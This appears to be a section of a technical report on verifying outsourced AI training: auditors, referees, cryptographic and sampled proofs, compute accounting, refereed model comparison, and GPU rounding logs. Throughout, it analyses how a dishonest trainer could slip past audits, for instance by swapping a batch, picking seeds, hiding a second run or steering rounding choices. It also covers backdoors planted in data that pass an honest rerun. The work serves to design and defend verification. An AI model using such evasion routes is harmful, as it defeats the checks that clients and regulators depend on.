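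Deliberate false alarms are worse than mistakes, because a dishonest auditor can choose when to raise them. One auditor working for a competitor could block every model the trainer produced, or demand money for staying quiet. An honest trainer would then need all n auditors to be honest, which at h = 70% and n = 5 happens only 17% of the time. Buterin calls this "N of N" and describes it as dystopian, because everyone has to behave and there is no backup if anyone fails.

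Without a referee, the any-alarm rule needs only one honest auditor to stop a bad model (1 of N for safety) but all N to let a good one through (N of N for liveness), because every auditor has a veto. A majority vote among five auditors needs three honest ones for each outcome. For a client with no referee, whose auditors are mostly honest but prone to mistakes, a majority vote would probably work better.

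### How a referee removes the veto

With a referee, the client can reject a model over one auditor's complaint without having to believe every complaint. If an auditor raises a false alarm, whether by lying or by mistake, it fails in the dispute procedure and the client keeps the model. A true alarm succeeds even if four other auditors contradict it.

A false alarm now leads to a dispute that the auditor loses, instead of the rejection of an honestly trained model. With five auditors and a 5% error rate, an honest trainer would face about one dispute every four runs on average. Each dispute in *Verde* takes less than 6% of the computation used for training, so false alarms would increase an honest trainer's computation by less than 1.5% on average.

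However, relying on the referee is itself a 1-of-1 assumption. If the referee decides correctly with probability r, the scheme protects the client with probability roughly r × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ). For five auditors with h = 70% and a referee who is right 95% of the time, that probability is 94.8%. If the referee were only as reliable as a single auditor (70%), it would be 69.8%, about the same as hiring one verifier.

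The scheme is worthwhile because a reliable referee is much easier to find than a reliable verifier of the whole run. A verifier has to own or rent the hardware for a complete rerun, and few people can check its conclusion. The referee only checks one operation or compares a few hashes, and others can repeat its work. The client can even act as the referee, and then it doesn't have to trust an outsider's ruling. This follows the advice in *Trust-efficient design* to rely on the same trust assumption twice instead of making two separate ones.

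But this works only when nobody except the client needs convincing. If the client wants to refuse payment, the trainer has to accept the ruling too, and it has as much reason to distrust a client judging its own case as the client has to distrust the trainer. They would need a court, an arbitrator or a blockchain that both accept.

### What the client still has to trust an auditor for

Srivastava and colleagues call the auditor a trusted third party despite their 1-of-n assumption, and they list not needing such an auditor as an advantage of cryptographic proofs. The use of a single auditor and the need for confidentiality partly explain this tension, and the rest comes from how their scheme uses evidence.

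In their scheme, a judge steps in only to settle a legal claim. Otherwise the client acts on the auditor's Merkle paths to two consecutive checkpoints, the last one on which the auditor and trainer agree and the first on which they differ. These paths prove where the two runs diverge, but not which run is correct. A lying auditor could invent a checkpoint and present paths of the same form. Someone has to rerun the training between the two checkpoints to find out who is right.

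If nobody does the rerun, the client has to trust the auditor, as it would a single trusted verifier. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the client can challenge an auditor whose evidence seems wrong, or turn to another auditor who disagrees. But if two auditors contradict each other, the client can only count votes. The 1-of-n claim by Srivastava and colleagues therefore holds for detection, since an honest auditor will notice any divergence in the weights, but the client can know that the detection is genuine only if the judge does the rerun.

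Even with a judge, every auditor has to keep the weights secret, so each added auditor makes a leak more likely. If each auditor independently keeps the secret with 90% probability, the weights stay secret 90% of the time with one auditor but only 59% of the time with five. Adding auditors therefore improves the client's chance of detection but weakens the trainer's confidentiality.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, for closed models, their scheme works only with auditors the trainer is willing to show the weights to. This gives the trainer some control over who audits it. A trainer with something to hide could cite confidentiality to refuse the auditors it fears, and those left would be less likely than a random selection to include an honest one.

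### Provers who cannot communicate

A multi-prover proof needs no honest party, as long as the client can keep the provers from communicating. The client asks the first prover several related questions about the computation, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what the first was asked, so it can't adapt its answer to the other questions. If both provers are lying, their answers will eventually conflict with each other or with the rules of the computation.

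Separating the provers forces the second one to behave as if it had written down all its answers in advance, so the client can catch an error in a very long computation by checking a few of those answers. This would not work with a single prover, because a prover that sees every question can invent answers to suit them.

In *Verifiable computation using multiple provers*, Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues (2014) designed a protocol of this kind for delegated computation that needs only two provers. Single-prover methods at the time either worked efficiently for a limited class of computations or required a computationally heavy setup, which was worthwhile only if the client reused it many times. In theory, the two-prover protocol avoids both problems. Their system, Clover, still requires setup work, but it handles problems that the restricted methods can't handle efficiently, and it performs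 as well as or better than the best systems that need a setup.

Refereed delegation needs at least one honest party but lets all parties communicate, whereas a multi-prover proof works even if every prover is dishonest, provided they can't communicate during the protocol. For outsourced training, honesty is probably the easier condition to satisfy, because a client has no practical way to stop two cloud providers from exchanging messages, and dishonest providers have a strong incentive to do so. Multi-prover proofs would fit better where someone can physically isolate the machines.

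### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, the client doesn't need auditors. The trainer translates the run into a very large set of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if the trainer carried out every operation correctly. It then produces a short certificate that they hold, which the client checks. Producing a valid certificate for a false claim would require breaking the underlying cryptography. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights or data except that the claim is true.

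The obstacle is the time a proof takes. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a zero-knowledge proof of training for deep neural networks, and Srivastava and colleagues compared it with their own rerun method. The proof took 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, with 10 million parameters and 16 images per batch. The rerun method took 6 seconds to train and audit a step, 220 times faster, even though Srivastava and colleagues used the larger original network. At 22 minutes per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years.

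The gap was smaller for simpler models. For one pass of logistic regression over about 262,000 data items, a proof system by Garg and colleagues took 72 seconds and produced a 350-megabyte proof, while the rerun took 7 seconds and used 106 kilobytes. But a client can usually train a logistic regression itself, so it has little need to outsource the work.

Later systems can handle much larger models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) lists several. zkLLM (2024) can prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, but not the rest of a training step. VeriLoRA (2026) can prove fine-tuning of models up to the same size, taking about 250 seconds per step on one A100 processor. It applies to LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. At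 that speed, proving 2,000 steps would take about six days and proving 100,000 steps about 290 days. A proof may therefore already be practical for a client with a short LoRA job, if the client accepts the kind of arithmetic these systems use.

Training on graphics processors uses floating-point numbers, which the processor rounds after each operation, while proof systems work in finite fields, where arithmetic is exact. Existing systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers first, and the proof covers this converted computation rather than the one the processor ordinarily performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this substitution for the use of finished models but not for checking a past training run. A client who only wants a correctly trained model could ask the trainer to use the fixed-point version throughout, but a regulator who wants to know what a company did on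 its own hardware does not have that option.

### Proving samples of a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would prove the actual floating-point operations in the pre-training of a very large model. It works in three stages:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots for six tensors in every layer at every step. A separate device records the traffic between the machines in the cluster.
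3. An auditor picks steps and individual tensor entries at random. The trainer reruns the relevant part and proves that the chosen entries agree with the published roots, the declared operation and, where they crossed the network, the recorded traffic.

The trainer produces these proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs a program and certifies that it ran correctly. The program receives the results from the trainer's processors and checks a sample of them instead of repeating the training step.

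Floating-point rounding makes this sampling necessary. With exact numbers, Freivalds' algorithm can quickly test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which avoids multiplying the two large matrices. In floating-point arithmetic, the test would reject correct results because the two sides add numbers in a different order and so round differently. The design instead recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, the check misses it about 95% of the time.

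For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that sampling reduces the work for one training step from about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints to 2.6 × 10¹³. Proving a complete step would then take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000. At that price, proving a run of 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million they assume for the training itself.

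They therefore propose to prove only selected pieces. Their plan for such a run includes 10 complete steps and 10,600 smaller challenges, for about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. Changes to the training process itself would add another 2% to 10%, mostly because the processors have to produce exactly the same bits when the trainer repeats a step. Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the training. Much of the difference comes from checking less of the run.

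A challenge can catch the foreign batch at step 61,000 in the running example only if it compares the batch at that step with the committed dataset. The 10 complete proofs would have a 0.01% chance of including that step. Even if all 10,610 challenges each examined the batch at a random step, the chance of detection would be only about 10%. An honest auditor who reruns everything would be certain to detect the foreign batch, as long as honest reruns agree.

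The design also still relies on people. The auditor must choose samples that the trainer can't predict. Someone other than the trainer must control the device that monitors the network, or the trainer could publish consistent commitments for a run that never happened. The proof replaces the auditor's rerun and protects the trainer's secrets, but the arrangement is still closer to 1 of 1 than to 0 of N.

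Most of the figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of exact repeatability at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight processors, but nobody has built the whole system. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The riskiest step is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which they say nobody has demonstrated even for a model with one million parameters. If it proves impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each word), both common in the largest systems.

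### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built and tested a lower-overhead system, *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), that records fingerprints and replays a sample of updates. With 1% of updates replayed while training continued, a 2-billion-parameter language model took at most 1.19 times as long to train and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

To save time, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashes the result to make a fingerprint, instead of recording the complete weights. Many different sets of weights could give the same fingerprint, so a trainer might look for a change that doesn't affect it. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change can't be confined to a few weights, which makes it easier for a replay to catch. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model in directions that, in theory, don't affect the fingerprint. The fingerprint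 still exposed every altered model for which they report results.

A replay rate of 1% gives good protection against cheating that extends over many updates. If the trainer falsifies k updates and only a replay can expose them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The probability of detection is 63% for 100 falsified updates and 99% for 459. Liu and Sharma's experiments, in which they spread the foreign data evenly over the run, agree with the theory. The system detected data poisoning almost every time at the amounts earlier research had found effective.

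The system records a hash of the data for every update, so a truthful record would immediately reveal the single foreign batch in the running example. If the trainer managed to record the hash of the prescribed batch while training on the foreign one, only a replay of step 61,000 could reveal the substitution, and the chance of that replay is 1%.

A small program controls the replays on the trainer's own machine and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or alter this program without invalidating the record, even though the trainer controls the training code, memory and storage around it. They protect the program by obfuscating its code, making it very hard to understand. A client that checks the record itself doesn't need an honest auditor, but it does need the trainer to be unable to break the obfuscation. Their formal proofs assume a stronger, cryptographically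 secure form of attestation, such as a zkVM, but they measured overheads for the obfuscated program.

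## What counts as cheating under the guarantee, and what escapes it

The honest auditor can miss conduct that the client would call cheating, because it only compares the trainer's checkpoints with the ones the specification leads to. This is true even if it reruns all 100,000 steps, its results are exactly reproducible, and it wins every dispute it should win.

In the notation used for the dispute procedure, the trainer cheats if its claimed hash differs from the hash of the true state, that is, if

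xₜ ≠ H(Sₜ) for at least one saved checkpoint.

Intent plays no part in this definition, so a memory fault that flips one bit counts as much as a deliberate change. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper on agreements between rival states, Cankaya points out that investigators cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was evasion, a stray cosmic ray or faulty checking software. He wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. A trainer that has already run the same job for someone else and hands over the old checkpoints has not cheated in this sense, even though it did no new work, because the client gets exactly the model it ordered.

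*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) separates two conditions that a training record should meet. The record consists of the data, settings and checkpoints that the trainer gives a verifier after the run. It is faithful if training on the declared data leads to those checkpoints. It is unique if the trainer could not have found a different dataset on which training would produce the same final weights. A rerun tests only whether the record is faithful. Uniqueness depends on how much freedom the trainer had to choose the data and settings. A client who fixes the data before the run removes most of that freedom, but a regulator who first sees the data afterwards does not.

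The table gives the result for six hard cases, assuming a complete rerun by an honest auditor.

| Case | Does the auditor detect it? | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps than the client paid for | Yes, if the specification fixes the number of steps | An exact stopping rule |
| One altered batch | Yes, if it changes a saved state | Nothing more needed |
| Harmful examples in the client's own data | No | Screening the data and testing the model |
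| Data order or random seed chosen by the trainer | No | A seed that the trainer does not control |
| A second, undeclared run | No | A record of all computing used |
| A different model delivered after the audit | No | A hash of the delivered weights |

### Skipped steps and altered batches

If the contract requires 100,000 training steps and the trainer stops after 60,000, it has to pass off its last state as the state after step 100,000. The auditor's final hash differs, and the trainer loses the dispute. But if the contract only requires training until the model "stops improving", two honest parties could stop at different points. The contract needs an exact rule, such as stopping once the error on a named test set has not fallen for 1,000 steps.

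The auditor also catches the foreign batch at step 61,000, unless that batch produces exactly the same update as the prescribed one, in which case the substitution doesn't harm the client.

Both answers depend on a complete rerun. Choi and colleagues consider this too expensive for routine use by a regulator, since a government that reran everything would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. They propose a cheaper test based on the tendency of models to memorise, for a while, the examples they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

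M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss is the model's error and held-out examples are ones the trainer did not use. In their experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia language models, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the example.

The test can also give an upper bound on how much a trainer could have skipped. The verifier sets a threshold so that only 10% of held-out examples have a rise in M below it. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so if the trainer skipped a share κ of a segment, at least κ × 10% of that segment's examples should fall below the threshold. If 2% do, the trainer skipped at most a fifth of the segment.

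Choi and colleagues' methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for training. They accept that any check that uses much less computing than a rerun will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples, so the foreign batch in the running example would probably escape. Srivastava and colleagues say that the method works only for supervised learning, in which the model learns from examples with known answers, and that models may not always memorise in this way.

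### Harmful examples in the client's own data

A supplier might have planted a backdoor in the training examples it sold the client. An honest rerun would reproduce the backdoor, so adding auditors would not help.

The client has to screen the examples before it fixes their hash, and test the finished model as well as it can. If someone finds the backdoor later, the hash still proves which examples went into the run, so the client can clear the trainer and pursue the supplier.

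Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because the base model may already contain a backdoor. A hash can show that the trainer started from the base model the client named, but not that the model was safe.

### A seed or data order chosen by the trainer

Someone has to choose the random seeds that the specification is supposed to fix in advance. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, the client supplies the dataset, the number of epochs and the other training settings, while the trainer supplies the randomness, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. The auditor copies the trainer's randomness, so it can confirm only that the trainer ran the job correctly with that randomness.

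The choice of data order can change the weights a lot. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in data order and found an average distance of 133.2 between their weights, compared with 1.1 for pairs that differed only in the type of graphics processor. They argue from these figures that a client who would accept any data order has little to fear from the trainer's much smaller freedom in rounding decisions. But the figures also suggest that a client who worries about rounding should worry more about a trainer that picks the order. A large distance does not by itself show that the trainer can steer the model towards a particular fault, since two random orders usually give models of similar quality.

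Researchers have shown that a trainer can exploit the freedom to choose starting weights or data, and Choi and colleagues warn that statistical tests of whether the starting weights look random are too loose to prevent this. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) relies partly on such a test. It proposes a trust that would supply public training data and try to verify that a developer used nothing else. The developer could first train on a private dataset and present the resulting weights as its starting point, so the trust would check both the chain of checkpoints and the randomness of the first one.

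Choi and colleagues instead have the trainer commit to its seed before training. A commitment stops the trainer from changing the seed later. To stop it from picking a convenient one in the first place, somebody else has to take part in the choice. If neither side trusts the other, they can use a standard method:

1. The client fixes the dataset and all other settings.
2. The trainer picks a long random number and sends the client its hash.
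3. The client picks a random number and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer reveals its own number, and the client checks it against the hash.
5. Both add the two numbers to get the seed, then derive the starting weights and data order from it by a rule in the specification.

The trainer can't adapt its number to the client's, and the client picks without knowing the trainer's, so the seed is random if either side picked at random. A trainer that dislikes the result could still refuse to reveal its number and ask to start again, so the contract should treat a refusal as a failure.

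### A second, undeclared run

A trainer might use the client's data to train another model for itself. In a regulated setting, it might show inspectors a harmless run while training a forbidden model on other machines. In both cases, the declared run passes the audit because the trainer followed that run's specification, and an honest auditor can't rerun a job it doesn't know about.

To rule out such runs, someone has to account for all the computing the trainer used. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for this with three parts:

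- Each specialised chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
- The owner of the chips keeps a training record for every model and has to match each fingerprint to one of them.
- Governments track the chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors then check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 1,000 of an owner's 10,000 chips, and each of those 1,000 recorded at least one fingerprint from the run, a sample of 44 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A fingerprint without a matching record exposes the run. The calculation covers only chips on the inspectors' list, so the system needs the third part.

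Shavit lists several gaps in the system. When he wrote, owners already had hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the security features the system needs. The system can't detect small training runs, including many fine-tuning jobs. Once a forbidden model exists, people can also copy its weights without leaving a trace.

Cankaya doubts that coarse totals, such as the amount of computing used for training or its share of all work, would be enough, because they show little about which model ran or what it was for. He proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that record a hash of everything the machines send and receive. The verifier later picks random samples of this traffic, and the owner has to explain them by repeating the work in a sealed environment. He would like the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The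 paper is a draft in which he invites experts to find mistakes, and it does not report a test of the complete system.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a related approach. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it, and the verifier picks outputs at random. The owner must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each one well. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work the outputs can carry to the outside world, even if that work goes unnoticed.

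These proposals are mainly meant for governments. A single client could hardly impose such monitoring on a cloud provider, so it would probably have to rely on its contract to keep the provider from reusing its data.

### A different model delivered after the audit

The auditor checks the checkpoints the trainer committed to, but the client uses whatever file the trainer sends, so a dishonest trainer could pass the audit with one model and deliver another.

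If the client receives the weights, it can close this gap with little computation by hashing the delivered file and checking, with a Merkle proof, that the hash belongs to the final checkpoint under the audited root. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a similar check. The trainer puts the details of the training into a hash tree and signs the root, and anyone who later receives weights can test whether they came from that training.

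The delivered file has to match the checkpoint exactly. Trainers often compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which changes the hash. The specification should therefore include the compression as a final step, so the auditor can repeat it.

A client who can use the model only through an interface cannot hash its weights. But an auditor who reran the whole job has its own copy of the correct model and can answer some of the same questions with the same settings. If honest answers are reproducible, different answers would reveal a swap. This works well if the trainer has replaced the model altogether, but less well if the trainer diverts only some requests to another model. If it diverts one in 10,000, a check of 1,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of including a diverted one.

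### Using one honest party to judge a model

Even if the client closes all these gaps, it knows only that it has the model it ordered. The model may still be bad, as the poisoned-data case shows. The client would benefit if one honest party among several could also help it judge the model's quality.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti and colleagues, revised March 2026) studies this question. A learner has to choose the better of two models with the help of two provers, at least one of them honest. Every input has a correct answer, called the ground truth, but finding even one may be expensive. In the paper's main example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction means making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them.

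Write h₀ and h₁ for the models and L(h) for a model's loss, its average error over inputs drawn from a known distribution. A refereed learning protocol has to satisfy

P(L(chosen model) ≤ α × min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η) ≥ 1 − β

whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does. Here α is the factor by which the chosen model may be worse than the better one, η is an additional fixed allowance, and β is the probability of failure. With α = 1.1 and η = 0, for example, if the better model is wrong on 2% of inputs, the chosen one may be wrong on at most 2.2%.

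The main result covers losses that count each answer as right or wrong. For any ε > 0, the learner can achieve α = 1 + ε and η = 0 with at most one query to the ground truth. Without provers, or with only one, it would need the correct answer for almost every possible input. Two very good models may differ on only one input in a billion, and a random test would probably never find that input.

### How the learner samples disagreements

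To tell which of two models is better, the learner needs a random sample of the inputs on which they disagree, because inputs on which they agree can't distinguish them. For yes-or-no questions, exactly one model is right on each disagreement. If one model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the other's, it is wrong on clearly more than half of the disagreements. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε² but does not depend on how rare the disagreements are. For ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the paper's formula gives about 32,500 samples.

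The learner can't find rare disagreements itself, and a dishonest prover could offer only examples that favour one model. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a method they call certifiable sampling. Suppose the models disagree on three inputs, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% among the disagreements. The learner draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.6. A covers 0 to 0.5 and B covers 0.5 to 0.8, so the correct sample is B. The learner's random number determines the sample, so neither prover can choose it.

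With billions of inputs, the learner can't add up the probabilities to check a prover's answer. Instead, one prover states the total and the totals for two halves of the inputs. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false, and the other prover points out such a half. They repeat this on that half until a single input remains, which the learner checks. For 100-bit inputs, this takes 100 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The search resembles the one for a disputed training step.

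The learner still needs the correct answers for its samples, so it asks both provers for them. If they agree, the answer is right, because one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the learner looks up the answer itself, which reveals which prover lied. From then on it uses only the other prover's answers, so it never has to look up a second one. In the protein example, the provers would have to do almost all of the laboratory work.

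### Why the factor rises to 3 + ε

When errors vary in size, counting them isn't enough, because one enormous error may outweigh thousands of small ones. The learner samples inputs more often where the two models' answers are far apart, since at least one model must be far from the truth there. It calculates each model's share of their combined error on each sampled input, then chooses the model with the smaller average share.

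Canetti and colleagues prove that this achieves α = 3 + ε for any loss that behaves like a distance. Suppose the better model has loss L and the other has more than (3 + ε)L. The average distance μ between their answers must then be more than (3 + ε)L − L = (2 + ε)L. The better model's average share of the error is at most L/μ, and so

share < L / ((2 + ε)L) = 1/(2 + ε) < 1/2.

The learner will therefore choose the better model if its sample is large enough. The guarantee is much weaker than the one for right-or-wrong answers. If one model's average error is two and a half times the other's, the learner may still choose the worse one.

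### How much work the provers may need

The learner's work stays manageable, but the provers may have to examine every possible input. Suppose each model answers "yes" to a single secret input and "no" to all others, and one model is the ground truth. A prover who can only query the models has to find one of the secret inputs, which could take about 10³⁰ attempts for 100-bit inputs.

Giving the provers the models' complete code does not remove the problem. Canetti and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula. They turn the formula into two models that differ exactly when the formula has a solution, and pick one at random as the ground truth. If the models are identical, the learner can only guess which one they picked, but if the models differ, the learner has to find the right one at least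 two thirds of the time. Repeating the protocol therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution. If both the learner and the provers were fast, this would give a fast method for 3-SAT, which most computer scientists believe doesn't exist.

Two further lower bounds show that the learner must be able to ask for the ground truth on an input of its choice and to look up how probable a given input is. If it lacks either ability and can only collect random examples, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/η, so it can't achieve η = 0. The proofs use a liar who behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the other model were the better one. The learner can't tell the liar from an honest prover until it sees an input that separates the models.

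The provers' work is manageable in some special cases. If each model depends on only j known bits of the input, a prover needs to try at most about 2²ʲ combinations, or roughly a million for j = 10. The work is also manageable if the client accepts a small fixed error. With α = 1 and η = 1%, the provers have to supply some multiple of 10,000 correct answers, and the learner still needs at most one query. If the client accepts α = 1 + ε as well, the number of correct answers the provers need depends only on ε and β.

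A fixed allowance would be reasonable for comparing ordinary performance, but not for finding backdoors. Suppose two models are identical except that one has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a billion. With η = 0, the learner would choose the clean model with high probability, however rare the trigger, but the honest prover might have to search the whole input space to find it. Raising the allowance to η = 1% makes the provers' work feasible, but the learner may then choose either model.

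The client also needs a second model for comparison. If the client's own data contained the backdoor, someone would have to train the second model on different data. The comparison also requires a correct answer, which is plausible for protein interactions but harder to define for a tutoring model like the one the education start-up ordered.

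## Why honest auditors must get identical results

A mismatch between the auditor's checkpoints and the trainer's is evidence of cheating only if two honest runs would have matched. But honest runs on different types of graphics processor (GPU) can give different weights, because the processors add numbers in different orders. The running example so far leaves out this problem.

### Why the order of additions matters

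Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the processor rounds after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. Neither calculation contains a mistake, but 100 and 101 have completely different hashes.

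The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so the differences start out much smaller. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125. If the machine then rounds both results to the 16-bit format, they become 23.390625 and 23.375, which are about 8,000 times as far apart.

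A matrix multiplication produces thousands or millions of sums, each often thousands of terms long. GPUs do not all add these terms in the same order, partly because their hardware differs. Modern GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in a single operation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the order of these additions differs between generations of tensor cores, and software cannot change it.

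Software combines the blocks differently on different GPUs for speed. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a common technique that splits a long sum into parts, computes each part with a separate group of threads, and then adds the partial sums. The best number of parts depends on the GPU's compute units. The software library version and the batch size can also change the order of addition.

Some programs let threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order of the additions then depends on timing, so even the same GPU can give different results in two identical runs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs of a language model on the same input differed from the first run. Srivastava and colleagues switched on their software's deterministic settings and got identical weights whenever they repeated a training run on one type of GPU.

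Srivastava and colleagues also found that sharing a random seed does not guarantee the same random numbers. Given the same seed, five types of GPU produced identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961 numbers, one type's list differed from the rest, and at 69,633 another's did. This affects dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. They solved the problem by generating long lists in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

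### What happens to an audit when honest runs differ

Suppose the trainer and the honest auditor in the running example use different types of GPU. Their states differ after step 1, so the dispute procedure ends at an operator in that step that both parties computed correctly. Whichever way the referee rules, nobody examines the foreign batch at step 61,000.

An honest trainer would face a false alarm in the same way. The client could avoid this by hiring only auditors with the trainer's type of GPU, but that leaves fewer auditors to choose from. The client could also accept small differences between results.

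Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, allowed small differences between the original training run and a rerun. The trainer saved its weights often. A verifier reran the segments where the weights changed most and accepted the record if the results were close enough to the saved weights. Other researchers later found that a trainer could forge such records.

The scheme also needed a lot of storage, because a hash can show that two sets of weights differ but not by how much. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving the complete weights of a small GPT-2 model would take 2.78 gigabytes per training step.

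Any tolerance on the final weights also gives a dishonest trainer some room to alter them. In the experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, honest runs on different GPUs ended at an average distance of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Suppose the client accepts any distance up to 1.3, about three standard deviations above the average. A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU can compute the weights the auditor will get, then change them by up to 1.3 in any direction. A lower limit would leave less room for this but cause more false alarms against honest trainers.

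A small change to a model's weights can still be harmful. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that two models with similar weights can behave differently, and that a dishonest participant might look for weights close to the correct ones that produce wrong predictions on chosen inputs. According to the survey, it is an open question how serious this risk is for realistic models.

### Rounding logs

Srivastava and colleagues still require identical results and try to remove the differences that hardware causes. If the client wants a model in 32-bit precision, the trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit results, so rounding usually removes them.

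Rounding fails to make two results match when they lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, the trainer's GPU might produce 2.4999 and the auditor's 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. In the experiments, rounding alone did not stop the runs from diverging.

The trainer therefore logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for every value it rounds. In this example the trainer logs "down", so the auditor, who would have rounded up, changes its 3 to a 2. Both parties then continue from the same number.

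The trainer records a rounding direction only for values near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, and the auditor copies it. For values close to a representable number, the trainer writes "ignore", because copying the direction could give the wrong result. If the trainer's GPU produces 3.0001 and the auditor's produces 2.9999, both round to 3, but the trainer rounds down and the auditor rounds up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 2.

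The trainer records a value's rounding direction when the value lies close to a boundary, and how close depends on the type of layer. For convolutions, which involve many additions, the threshold is about 0.2 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. For layer normalisation, where GPUs hardly differ, it is 0.001 of the gap. The method assumes a limit on how much two GPUs can differ in one operation, which Srivastava and colleagues put at a quarter of a gap. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this limit. If two GPUs exceeded it even once, an honest auditor could accuse an honest trainer.

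Srivastava and colleagues tested the method with all pairings of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. The auditor reproduced the trainer's weights exactly in every pairing.

| | ResNet-50 (image classifier) | GPT-2 (language model) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Job | Full training, 100 epochs | Fine-tuning, 1 epoch |
| Trainer's time per step | 1.2 times the baseline | 1.4 times the baseline |
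| Auditor's time per step | 1.3 times the baseline | 1.7 times the baseline |
| Compressed log per step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Auditor's corrections per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The baseline leaves out the rounding and the writing to disk. Srivastava and colleagues also list the extra time needed for higher-precision training as a limitation.

The main overhead is storage. With 50,000 images in batches of 64, the ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, and its log takes up roughly 7.5 terabytes. The GPT-2 run has about 2,150 steps and needs 43 gigabytes. These are the sizes after packing five entries into each byte, which is possible because five three-way choices have only 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256 values.

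The auditor uses almost none of this data. For ResNet-50, about 25 of about 456 million entries per step lead to a correction, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need. Coarser rounding reduces the number of corrections. When the parties also set the last six bits of each 32-bit number to zero, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests and the model's accuracy did not change, but training took longer.

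### How a trainer could exploit its rounding choices

The auditor copies some rounding decisions from the trainer it is supposed to check. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU in advance and can work out which values will lie close to a rounding boundary on both machines. The trainer can round each of these values either way, so if there are n of them, it can choose among 2ⁿ models that all pass the audit.

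For the GPT-2 job, 21 corrections per step over 2,150 steps make n about 45,000. A trainer could not try all 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but during the run it might choose whichever rounding direction moves the model closer to the trainer's goal at each correction.

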